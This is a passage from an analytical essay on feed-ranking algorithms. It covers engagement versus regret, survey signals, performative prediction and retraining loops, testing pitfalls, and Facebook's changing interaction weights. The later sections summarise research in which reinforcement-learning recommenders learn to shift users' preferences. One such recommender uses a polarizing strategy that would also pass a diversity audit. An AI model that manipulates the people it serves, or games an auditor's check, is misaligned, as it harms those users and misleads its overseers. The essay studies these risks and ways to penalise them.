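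The sample was young and 56 percent Democratic. The comparison may also understate the ranker's influence, because people often follow accounts that the ranker has shown them, and those accounts supply the "most recent" tweets. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, and some participants may have claimed to want a calmer feed than they would read. But if their answers were even roughly honest, a ranker can't use replies alone to identify the political posts people would rather not see.

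### What has no sensor

Control engineers call a state of a process observable if they can work it out from the sensor readings. Regret is not observable from engagement, because a user who enjoyed an hour of videos and another who wishes they had gone to bed can leave identical records.

Clicks can miss whether people feel their time was well spent. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared a recommender that predicted which news article a person actually wanted to read with one that predicted which article they would ideally want to read. Among the 2,504 participants for whom the two made different choices, 52 percent chose to read the "actual" recommendation and 40 percent the "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, and people enjoyed the "actual" choices more. But those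 who got "ideal" choices felt their time was better spent (4.26 against 3.87 on a seven-point scale) and believed more strongly that the company had their interests at heart (4.00 against 3.43).

A company that compared only clicks would have picked the recommender that people trusted less. But the study covered only one article per person, so it can't show whether trust grows or fades over months of use.

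The state of public debate is even harder to observe because it isn't a property of any one user. A platform can count views of misinformation or survey people about hostile encounters, but neither measure would show whether people can still settle a disagreement. Meta ran such a survey, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS), which asked users what they had experienced over the past seven days.

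A team couldn't use surveys of broader outcomes, such as well-being and polarization, to judge each small change to a ranker, because the effects are usually too small to detect without very large samples. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, an experimenter needs about 6,300 answers in each of two groups. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 157,000 in each.

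### Asking people

Platforms can get more detailed feedback by asking about individual posts, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks a random sample of Facebook users how well the short video they just watched matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict the answers, and its prediction is added to the ranking formula as one more input, which slightly raises some videos and lowers others.

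In the survey, users said that only 48.3 percent of the videos Facebook's earlier rules had identified as matching their interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2 percent. In A/B tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34 percent.

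These are good results for one added signal, but the survey signal is less independent of engagement than it looks. Very few people answer the survey, so for nearly every video the ranker uses a predicted answer, based partly on the main ranker's forecasts of likes, viewing time and other reactions. If happy and regretful viewers behave alike and have similar histories, their predicted answers will be alike too. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4 percent of the variation.

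People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Suppose half of a platform's users are satisfied, and 4 percent of satisfied users answer a survey but only 2 percent of dissatisfied users do. Two-thirds of the answers will come from satisfied users. Meta corrects for such differences by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of users who answer less often. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a correction of this kind, based on characteristics including age, region and activity on the platform. It works if those characteristics explain who answers, but bias remains if dissatisfied users are less likely to answer than satisfied users with the same characteristics.

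*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats survey answers as a direct reflection of users' true satisfaction. This seems too generous, since answers also depend on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had often found that answers differed significantly depending on whether the survey asked if a post makes the user angry or if it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and a question that nearly everyone answers the same way gives a ranker little information.

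The choice of survey question also determines what the ranker can learn. Bakhshi and colleagues, who work at Meta, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, predicted next-day return better than engagement or two other survey questions did. A ranker that used predicted answers improved retention, engagement and content quality in a 14-day test. However, the question would miss some kinds of regret, because someone who can't stop watching videos they regret might truthfully answer "very likely."

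### Buttons and quality scores

Buttons such as "not interested" let users give feedback whenever they want, but on most platforms only a few percent of people use controls other than following accounts. A control's default setting can matter more than the control itself. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 percent kept them hidden when the setting was on by default.

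Negative buttons are informative even though few people use them. When Facebook added a prediction of dislikes, based on signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, the share of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent, and users rated posts as more worth their time. But some people report or block posts just to reduce their reach, so platforms may have to limit how much these signals count.

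Platforms can also score a post's quality independently of the viewer, using paid raters or a classifier, or they can look at who engages with it. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments tended to be of much higher quality when they attracted engagement from across the political spectrum. Rewarding this kind of engagement still relies on likes and replies, but it makes it harder for a post to succeed by pleasing only one side.

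### The platforms' reply

People who work on rankers object that companies don't simply maximize short-term engagement. Arcamona and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, write that Instagram aims to provide value to users rather than keep them on the app as long as possible. As evidence, they cite its use of surveys and its rules against recommending sensationalist or misleading posts, however much engagement those posts get.

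Cunningham and colleagues help explain why this can be true even when a ranking formula consists mostly of predicted reactions. They distinguish among company-wide goals (such as the number of daily users), a team's goals over 6 to 12 months, the results used to decide whether to launch a feature, and the terms in the ranking formula. Predicted engagement can also serve the company's long-term goal. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham reports that long-run retention in experiments is consistently much higher with engagement-ranked feeds than with unranked ones.

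The reply describes companies' goals convincingly, but retention is also a flawed measure, since people sometimes return to things they regret. Short-term engagement also remains important inside companies. Cunningham notes that individual teams often have targets for it and that the tests used to decide whether to launch a feature typically last only one or two weeks.

A two-week test may be too short to show the benefits of quality. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month they were viewing about 0.4 percent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. A team that looked only at viewing time over two weeks would probably have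 rejected the change.

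## Retraining on data the ranker helped to create

Retraining creates a second, slower loop, because a platform trains each new version of its ranker on reactions to posts that earlier versions chose. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this kind of loop a general mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it forecasts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

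Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, whichever model is deployed. In performative prediction, the distribution D(θ) depends on the deployed model's parameters θ, so replacing the model also changes the data. Engineers usually respond by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to them and repeat.

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data it would produce. The stable model and the optimal model usually differ.

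### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A feature x is either 1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability

½ + (μ + εθ)x

The model's forecast of that probability is ½ + θx. Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence (in the opinion models, ε is the amount of exploration).

Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. When x is 1 and there is no forecast, the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model fitted to those data has θ = 0.1 and forecasts 60 percent, but the forecast raises the chance to 62.5 percent. Retraining then sets θ to 0.125, which raises the chance again. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so θ approaches μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.133.

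To find the optimal model, we need the average squared error of each model on the data it produces, which is

¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.2.

| Model | θ | Forecast when x = 1 | Actual chance | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted before any forecast | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.2300 |

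The optimal model has the lowest error even though its forecast is five percentage points too high. The overestimate adds 0.0025 to the error, but the forecast also makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by 0.0047. Retraining would undo this advantage by moving θ from 0.2 to 0.15, then to 0.1375, and then toward 0.133.

In a feed, x could be 1 for posts in favor of car-free streets and −1 for posts against, and heads could stand for a click. A higher forecast moves a post up the feed, where more people look at it. Over time, the higher forecast may also change what the user thinks. Either effect could make ε positive.

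Left alone, this user would click on 60 percent of posts in favor and 40 percent of those against. Under the stable ranker, the figures are 63 and 37 percent. The ranker caused this shift, but its error rate doesn't reveal it because the forecasts are exactly right. The optimal ranker, which is optimal only in having the lowest prediction error, would widen the gap to 65 and 35 percent. A system built to reach that optimum would have an incentive to make its users more predictable.

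### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β measures how strongly the error's slope responds to changes in the data or parameters. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, each retraining removes three-quarters of the remaining distance. Performative power, a quantity related to ε, measures how far a platform can change people's behavior.

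Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A feed might behave a little like this if users tired of any subject the ranker promoted heavily. The theorem doesn't directly cover a ranker like X's, because the error of a large neural network doesn't rise steadily from a single best setting of its parameters.

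The condition limits the model's influence, yet a ranker's influence on clicks may be very large. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can work well even then. In his example, the time people spend watching a video is

α × (quality) + β × (predicted watch time)

The prediction matters because the platform gives videos with high predictions more prominence, and β here is the strength of that influence. Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.9. Each retraining then keeps 90 percent of the old prediction and adds 10 percent of the video's quality. Any initial error halves about every seven retrainings, and the predictions end up equal to quality. If β were above 1, predictions would grow without limit, but a large enough penalty on high predictions would prevent this and still leave the videos ranked by quality.

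This is encouraging, but "quality" here means the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the ranker. If frightening videos hold people's attention wherever they appear, repeated retraining will lead the ranker to score videos by how frightening they are.

The result also changes if some videos gain more from prominence than others. Suppose one video has a stable component of 10 seconds, and each predicted second adds 0.2 seconds of viewing. Its prediction settles at 10/(1 − 0.2), or 12.5 seconds. Another video has a stable component of 8 seconds, but each predicted second adds 0.5 seconds, so its prediction settles at 16 seconds and it ranks first. Hardt acknowledges that unequal influence can distort the stable predictions in this way.

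Hardt's proof also requires every kind of item to stay in the data, however rarely. A feed that shows 35 posts out of a few thousand may not meet this requirement. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies models that get outcome data only for the cases they accept. For example, a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

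Their main example can be applied to a feed. Suppose every user likes every post they see, and nine in ten posts are text while the rest are videos. A ranker that shows only videos collects only likes for videos. Retraining on those likes gives video as much weight as the model's settings allow, whereas a model trained on reactions to all posts would give it none. The two models differ as much as possible, even though the ranker has not changed anyone's behavior.

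### Simulations of repeated retraining

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) is an influential simulation study of a recommender retrained on its own logs. It simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed, so any effect of retraining had to come through the data. At each step, every user picked one item based on what they knew of their own preferences and how high the item appeared in the list.

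They compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on each user's true preferences. In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds without recommendations. In the other, they began training after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

To measure how alike users had become, they paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that either had chosen. If two users each choose ten items and have five in common, the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

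When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, but the difference soon faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have. This excess grew with further retraining, but users did not value their choices correspondingly more. Users whose behavior converged most also tended to get less value from their choices.

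The comparison between training once and training repeatedly does not fully isolate the effect of retraining. The recommenders trained once had five times as many rounds of data from before recommendations began. They also could recommend only items that existed when they were trained, and users never chose the same item twice, so their influence may have faded partly because users had run out of the best recommendations. The comparison with ideal recommendations is stronger evidence that retraining made people more alike than their tastes warranted.

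### The diversity paradox

Earlier studies had reported a "diversity paradox", in which recommendations make each person's consumption more varied but the whole population's less so. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulations based on records of real purchases and listening. The data covered 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items on Amazon, and 366 listeners and 9,254 artists on the music service Last.fm.

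A 24-month simulation retrained eight recommenders at the end of each month. Simulated users made a set share of their choices from a list of 20 recommendations and the rest using a model of independent choice. The share made from the list, called the adoption rate, ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item is consumed equally and approaches 1 as consumption concentrates on a few items. They calculated it for each person and for the whole population, and used the Jaccard index to measure similarity between users. The table compares results at the end of the simulation under full adoption and no adoption.

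| Effect of full adoption | Amazon | Last.fm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual concentration | Little change or a modest fall | Sharp fall |
| Collective concentration | Generally rose, in one case from 0.71 to 0.95 | Little change |
| Similarity between users | More than doubled under three recommenders | Rose by at most about 15 percent |

The Amazon results show how the paradox can arise. When shoppers add a few products that everyone else is also buying, their own baskets become more varied but the market becomes more uniform. SpectralCF, the recommender whose collective concentration rose from 0.71 to 0.95, directed demand almost entirely to the top items. In one comparison, raising its adoption rate from 20 to 80 percent increased purchases of coffee by 36 percent and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86 percent. Another recommender, ItemKNN, also increased purchases of less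 popular items. On Last.fm, some of the apparent variety came from listeners spreading their time more evenly over artists they already knew.

Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each simulation month by month and found that individual consumption became more concentrated over time in both datasets. They conclude that the individual gains in diversity are illusory. This seems too strong. Concentration rose at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, at which no one follows a recommendation, so recommendations can't be the only cause.

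Some of the rise may come from the measure itself, which counts everything a person has consumed so far. Someone who has bought four products once each has a Gini coefficient of 0. If they then buy coffee four more times, it rises to 0.375, although they haven't given anything up. Comparing adoption rates in the same month better isolates the recommender's effect. In that comparison, Last.fm listeners who followed recommendations still had more varied consumption after two years.

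Together, these two simulations suggest that retraining can make a population's choices more alike, but that the size of the effect depends heavily on the recommender and the market. Neither includes users who write posts or argue with each other, so they are better evidence about shops and music services than about public debate.

### Why a held-out test misses the problem

Engineers commonly test a ranker by holding out part of the logs, training on the rest and checking how well the model predicts the held-out part. This detects a model that has memorized its training data. But both parts record how users responded to posts chosen by the same earlier ranker, so both have the same distortions.

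The biased coin shows how this test can lead to the wrong model. On data collected under the stable model, that model has an error of 0.2322 and the model with θ = 0.2 has an error of 0.2367, so the stable model does better on the test. But deploying the model with θ = 0.2 would change the data, and its error would then be 0.2300.

The mistake can be much larger. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a model's forecasts can match the outcomes it produces for every group of people while explaining none of the variation in those outcomes. Such a model can even have the highest error of any available model when each is judged on the data it would produce.

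The coin can do this if it has no bias of its own (μ = 0) and responds strongly to forecasts (ε = 0.8). A model with θ = 0 forecasts 50 percent every time and is right about the odds, but its squared error is 0.25. A model with θ = 0.5 forecasts heads with certainty when x is 1 and tails with certainty when x is −1. It is right 90 percent of the time, so its squared error is only 0.10. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 each time, which gradually turns the second model into the first, even though each new model fits the latest data better than the one it replaces.

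Testing on logs also favors rankers similar to the one that collected them. Chaney and colleagues point to MovieLens, a research website whose film ratings many researchers use to test recommenders. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, so other recommenders of that kind will probably do well on its data.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to concentration in Barlacchi and colleagues' Amazon simulations. In the initial held-out test, 9.5 percent of SpectralCF's top ten recommendations matched later purchases, compared with 7.7 percent for ItemKNN. An engineer who chose the more accurate model would have picked the one that concentrated demand more. Counting the items each model recommended would have been more useful, since SpectralCF covered about 2 percent of the catalog and ItemKNN about 61 percent.

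*Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) argues that a held-out test measures a model at only one point in time, although engineers will soon retrain it. The paper proposes retraining each model during the test to see how well it retains old patterns and how quickly it adapts to new ones. This is an improvement, but a test on fixed logs still can't show how users would have reacted to different recommendations.

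### Live tests can share the loop

An A/B test measures real reactions to a new ranker, but the old and new rankers often learn from the same pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found evidence of this on a recommender with millions of users. The new ranker promoted recently published content in some countries, while other countries kept the old ranker. Among the countries that kept the old ranker, engagement with the promoted content was higher where users had previously watched or read more of the same things as users in the countries with the new ranker.

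This is some of the best field evidence that the training loop operates on a real platform. Users in one country changed the data, which apparently changed the recommendations in another. Randomizing whole countries makes it less likely that people heard about the content from friends in the treated group, though it can't rule this out.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that shared data can even reverse the result of a test. Suppose 50 percent of users would like one post and 60 percent would like another. A ranker that never explores may see a few bad reactions to the better post and stop showing it, and then get likes from only 50 percent of users. A second ranker keeps learning by showing the weaker post in a tenth of its recommendations, and gets likes from 59 percent.

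In an A/B test with shared data, the first ranker can learn from the second one's exploration which post is better. It then gets 60 percent and wins the test. If the company gives it to everyone, no ranker is exploring when the next posts arrive, and the first ranker can get stuck again. Li and colleagues suggest increasing the winner's share of users in stages. If overall results get worse as its share grows, the test probably picked the wrong ranker.

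Training each ranker only on data from its own users removes the sharing, but it leaves both rankers with less data and may hurt one more than the other. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighted training, in which each ranker gives less weight to data it would have been unlikely to collect. Brennan and colleagues note that this requires an estimate of how likely each ranker is to recommend each item, which may be hard to get.

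### Correcting the data for exposure

The same idea can correct a ranker's ordinary training data. Engineers divide each reaction by the chance that the user would see the post, as with the correction for position bias. Suppose the ranker shows the street post to 800 of 1,000 supporters of car-free streets and to 100 of 1,000 opponents.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
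| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Users who saw the post | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Clicks | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Clicks divided by chance of exposure | 600 | 200 | 800 |

The raw click rate is 500 out of 900, or 56 percent. The corrected rate is 800 out of 2,000, or 40 percent, which is what the platform would have found by showing the post to everyone.

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) tested a version of this correction on a live search engine for scientific articles. The researchers trained one ranker on 5,437 clicks, weighted according to the estimated chance that a user would look at each position, and another on the same clicks without weights. They then mixed the two rankers' results. Users' clicks favored the corrected ranker in 95 comparisons and the uncorrected one in 60, with 102 ties. Chaney and colleagues also tried reweighting in their simulation and found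 that it could make users less alike while increasing the value they got, though they describe this work as preliminary.

The correction becomes unreliable when exposure is rare. In the table, each opponent's click counts as ten, so five extra clicks would raise the estimate for the whole population from 40 to 42.5 percent. For posts that the ranker never shows to a group, the platform needs randomized exposure, which gives every post some chance of reaching every user but makes feeds less relevant. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies a platform whose users may leave after unsatisfying recommendations. In its model, the platform's best policy is to explore at first and stop exploring after a finite time.

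Valdrighi and colleagues offer a remedy that doesn't require showing the missing items. Engineers set a range for the probability of each unobserved outcome and train the model against the worst case within those ranges. In a simulated lending system, the resulting model did nearly as well as one trained on every outcome. But the guarantee weakens as the ranges widen and the share of unobserved outcomes grows. The method would probably help a feed much less than a lender, because a feed gets reactions to only a small fraction of its candidate posts, while a lender might see outcomes for half of its applicants.

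### People who have already changed

Reweighting and randomization can correct a mistaken estimate of what users want now, but they can't show what those users would have wanted under a different ranker. In Rossi and colleagues' opinion model, a user who starts out neutral can settle at an opinion of 0.45 in favor of car-free streets and click on 72.5 percent of the articles that support them. If the platform then showed a small random sample of articles, it would measure this preference accurately, but it couldn't tell from the sample that the user's click rate started at 50 percent.

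Fully balanced content would return this user to neutral, but only by changing the feed itself. Engineers who add a small random sample to improve their data shouldn't expect the same effect.

The original theory of performative prediction leaves this problem out by assuming that the same model always produces the same data. That is reasonable for position effects, which disappear when a post moves down the feed, but wrong for lasting changes in users' opinions. A ranker deployed after a year of one-sided recommendations will produce different data than it would have at the start, because the users' opinions have changed.

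*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on every model deployed so far, and gives recommenders as an example. It calls a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower error on the data that the sequence produced. This framework fits a feed better, but that data still comes from models the platform chose, so a sequence could be stable even if it influenced users for years.

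The population can also change because people leave or never join. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a loop that begins with training data that underrepresent some groups. The recommender makes less accurate predictions for those groups and shows them less relevant items. They then engage less, which makes the underrepresentation worse. Reweighting the exposure of the remaining users doesn't recover the reactions of those who left.

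Lessons from existing users may not apply to people who haven't joined yet. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a worst case in which existing users fulfill a model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite. For instance, an app might predict that people want political arguments, and its current users might respond by arguing more, while everyone else hears about the arguments and stays away. The app's logs would then show growing demand for political arguments. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how wrong such conclusions can be. They also find a basic trade-off, in which the more a model changes the world, the harder it is to learn from the resulting data.

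## How the objective drifts

Objective drift is a growing gap between what designers meant a system to achieve and what it in effect optimizes. Retraining keeps a ranker's predictions current, but it does not show whether the company should still pursue the outcomes being predicted. A feed's objective can drift because people learn to produce whatever the ranker rewards, because the ranker changes the preferences users judge it by, or because a company keeps adopting whichever version wins a short test.

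### Facebook rewards conversation

In January 2018, Facebook began to favor posts from friends and family over posts from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more value from it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports another motive, found in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

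Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points it assigned for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different words. It could then multiply the comment's 30 points by 0.5 if the commenter and the poster only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. If a stranger answers a post about car-free streets with "People like you are ruining this city," the comment earns 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends if those count in full.

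A team set these values in a little over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used experiments to predict how much more people would post if they received extra likes or comments. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the internal document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The formula accounted for a comment's length and whether it came from a friend or a stranger, but not for whether it was kind or cruel.

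The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures, since the fall in comments slowed and more people used the site each day. The problems came from people who wrote for the feed professionally. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that the company's most divisive posts were spreading furthest, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

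This is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being informative once people have a reason to push it up. Long comments may have been a decent sign of meaningful contact until publishers had a strong incentive to provoke them.

Publishers and parties also had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, and BuzzFeed had just lost 13 percent of its traffic. But an internal Facebook analysis in November 2018 supported their complaints. It showed that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts carrying them drew more negative comments, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. This is good evidence that negativity brought publishers more traffic, though it doesn't show how many of them acted on that incentive.

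Facebook responded to the reporting in an internal memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, arguing that polarization in the US began rising decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media use is high. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that ranking divided America, but it doesn't address the narrower finding that the ranker rewarded provocation.

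*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had left almost no downside to adding a friend, because the feed would hide that person's dull posts anyway. If so, ranking was weakening the link between being someone's Facebook friend and caring about them, just as the company began to rely on that link more heavily through its closeness multipliers.

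### Repairing the weights

Facebook changed the points for emoji reactions several times. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that an emoji reaction was worth five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, Facebook cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

The headline is a little misleading because, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects, Facebook had given all the emoji reactions a weight of five, not just anger. Angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week in 2020, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, a week's angry reactions would add up to about 2 billion points and a week's love reactions to 55 billion. The weight on anger did harm because, as Facebook's data scientists found, angry reactions were much more frequent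 on misinformation and low-quality political news. After Facebook cut that weight to zero, users got less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't fall.

Facebook introduced its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric as a stand-in for well-being, but a change meant to improve the feed could later be rejected because it lowered MSI. Part of the ranker boosted posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Facebook removed this boost for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests showed that removing it reduced false content. Staff then proposed removing it more widely. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

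MSI became a poor guide to Facebook's commercial goals. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that optimizing for it no longer increased the number of visits. There is still some merit to the argument that nothing drifted because Facebook wanted more comments all along and got them.

Meta's later corrections were much blunter. In a July 2022 update to *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), Meta announced that Facebook had reduced the weight of comments and shares in ranking political posts worldwide. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the company had earlier tried demoting sensitive topics more harshly, after which views of news publishers fell and complaints about misinformation grew.

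Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, followed 40 US news organizations and found that reactions to their posts fell by about 78 percent over those years, while reactions to 21 pages for shops, sports leagues and the like rose by 78 percent. The fall was largest for low-quality news. In January 2025 Meta ended its policy of showing less political content, and reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality outlets. Reactions are only a proxy for how often Facebook showed the posts, but the publishers kept posting throughout, so a shortage of news posts can't explain the fall. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* now describes treating political posts more like any others.

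### When the ranker changes its users

Publishers adapted to Facebook's ranker deliberately, but drift can also happen when nobody is trying to exploit the ranker, if its recommendations change the people whose reactions determine its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a model's input data caused by the model's own outputs. A recommender that engineers judge by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, either because their interests have changed or because less predictable users have left.

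Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prompts a driver to brake and so makes its own forecast wrong. The risk depends on whether the learning algorithm can benefit from a harmful shift. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if an algorithm would not learn to act on it, no matter how long it trained. For instance, an algorithm that learns only from the next click gets no credit for making later clicks more likely. Changing the algorithm can reveal the incentive even if the company keeps the same measure of success.

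Switching to reinforcement learning over a long horizon could be such a change. The argument that it gives a ranker reason to change its users has five premises:

1. What the ranker shows people affects what they will want later.
2. Some preferences bring more engagement than others, perhaps because they are stronger, more predictable or better supplied with content.
3. The ranker learns to maximize total engagement over many recommendations.
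4. The horizon is long enough for the gain to exceed the engagement lost while changing the user.
5. The algorithm can discover this strategy from its data.

If all five hold, the ranker will learn to change people, even though no one designed it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves part of this for a simplified user with two possible sets of preferences. If average long-run reward is higher after the user's preferences change than it could be otherwise, changing them is optimal when the horizon is long enough.

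Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which the premises hold. They call user tampering learnable if a recommender could get more reward by influencing users' preferences. A recommender exploits user tampering if its choices differ from those it would have learned if recommendations had no such influence.

The recommender showed each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Seeing right-wing articles made this user more likely to click left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75 percent. Using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It spent about the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, then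 showed mostly articles from the opposing side until about halfway, and then switched to the user's own side. It treated both left-wing and right-wing users this way, but not centrists, because it had no way to polarize them.

A rough calculation shows why this strategy increases total clicks. Each right-wing article shown to the left-wing user loses 0.3 expected clicks, so eight of them lose 2.4. If those eight brought the user up to the 75 percent limit, each left-wing article afterward would gain 0.35 clicks, and 15 of them would gain 5.25. A recommender that planned only ten articles ahead would not recover the lost clicks. The strategy would also look good to an auditor who checked for diverse content, because its manipulative phase consists of showing users articles from the opposing side.

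The manipulative strategy depends on Kasirzadeh and Evans's assumption that opposing views polarize people, for which they cite experimental evidence. It earned rewards similar to those of a crude alternative, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the source that had done best. Training nevertheless kept converging on the manipulative strategy. That is worrying, but the similar rewards also suggest that a platform might be able to rule out such strategies without losing much reward.

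It is less clear whether an algorithm could find such a strategy on a real platform. The researchers chose Q-learning because it provably finds the best strategy in a problem this small. On a real feed, ranking changes usually have only small effects on well-being and polarization within six months. If they change what people want to see just as slowly, an algorithm that tracks users for a few sessions would probably miss the shift, although a platform with a billion users has a lot of data to learn from.

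### Putting a price on changed preferences

A platform could try to predict how a new ranker would change users' preferences and penalize the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a neural network learns to infer each user's preferences from logs of what past users saw and chose. Engineers then use the network to simulate how those preferences would develop under a ranker they haven't launched.

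To decide which preference changes count as safe, the researchers used two reference points, a user's initial preferences and those the same user would have developed with a random feed. Their penalized ranker maximizes the sum of three engagement scores for the items users choose, one under their actual preferences and one for how the same items would score under each reference point.

One experiment simulated users who would become more predictable, and so more profitable, if they came to hold certain preferences. It compared short-sighted rankers, which maximized the score of the next recommendation, with rankers that used reinforcement learning (RL) to maximize the score over a longer period.

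| Items judged by | Short-sighted | RL | Short-sighted, penalized | RL, penalized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
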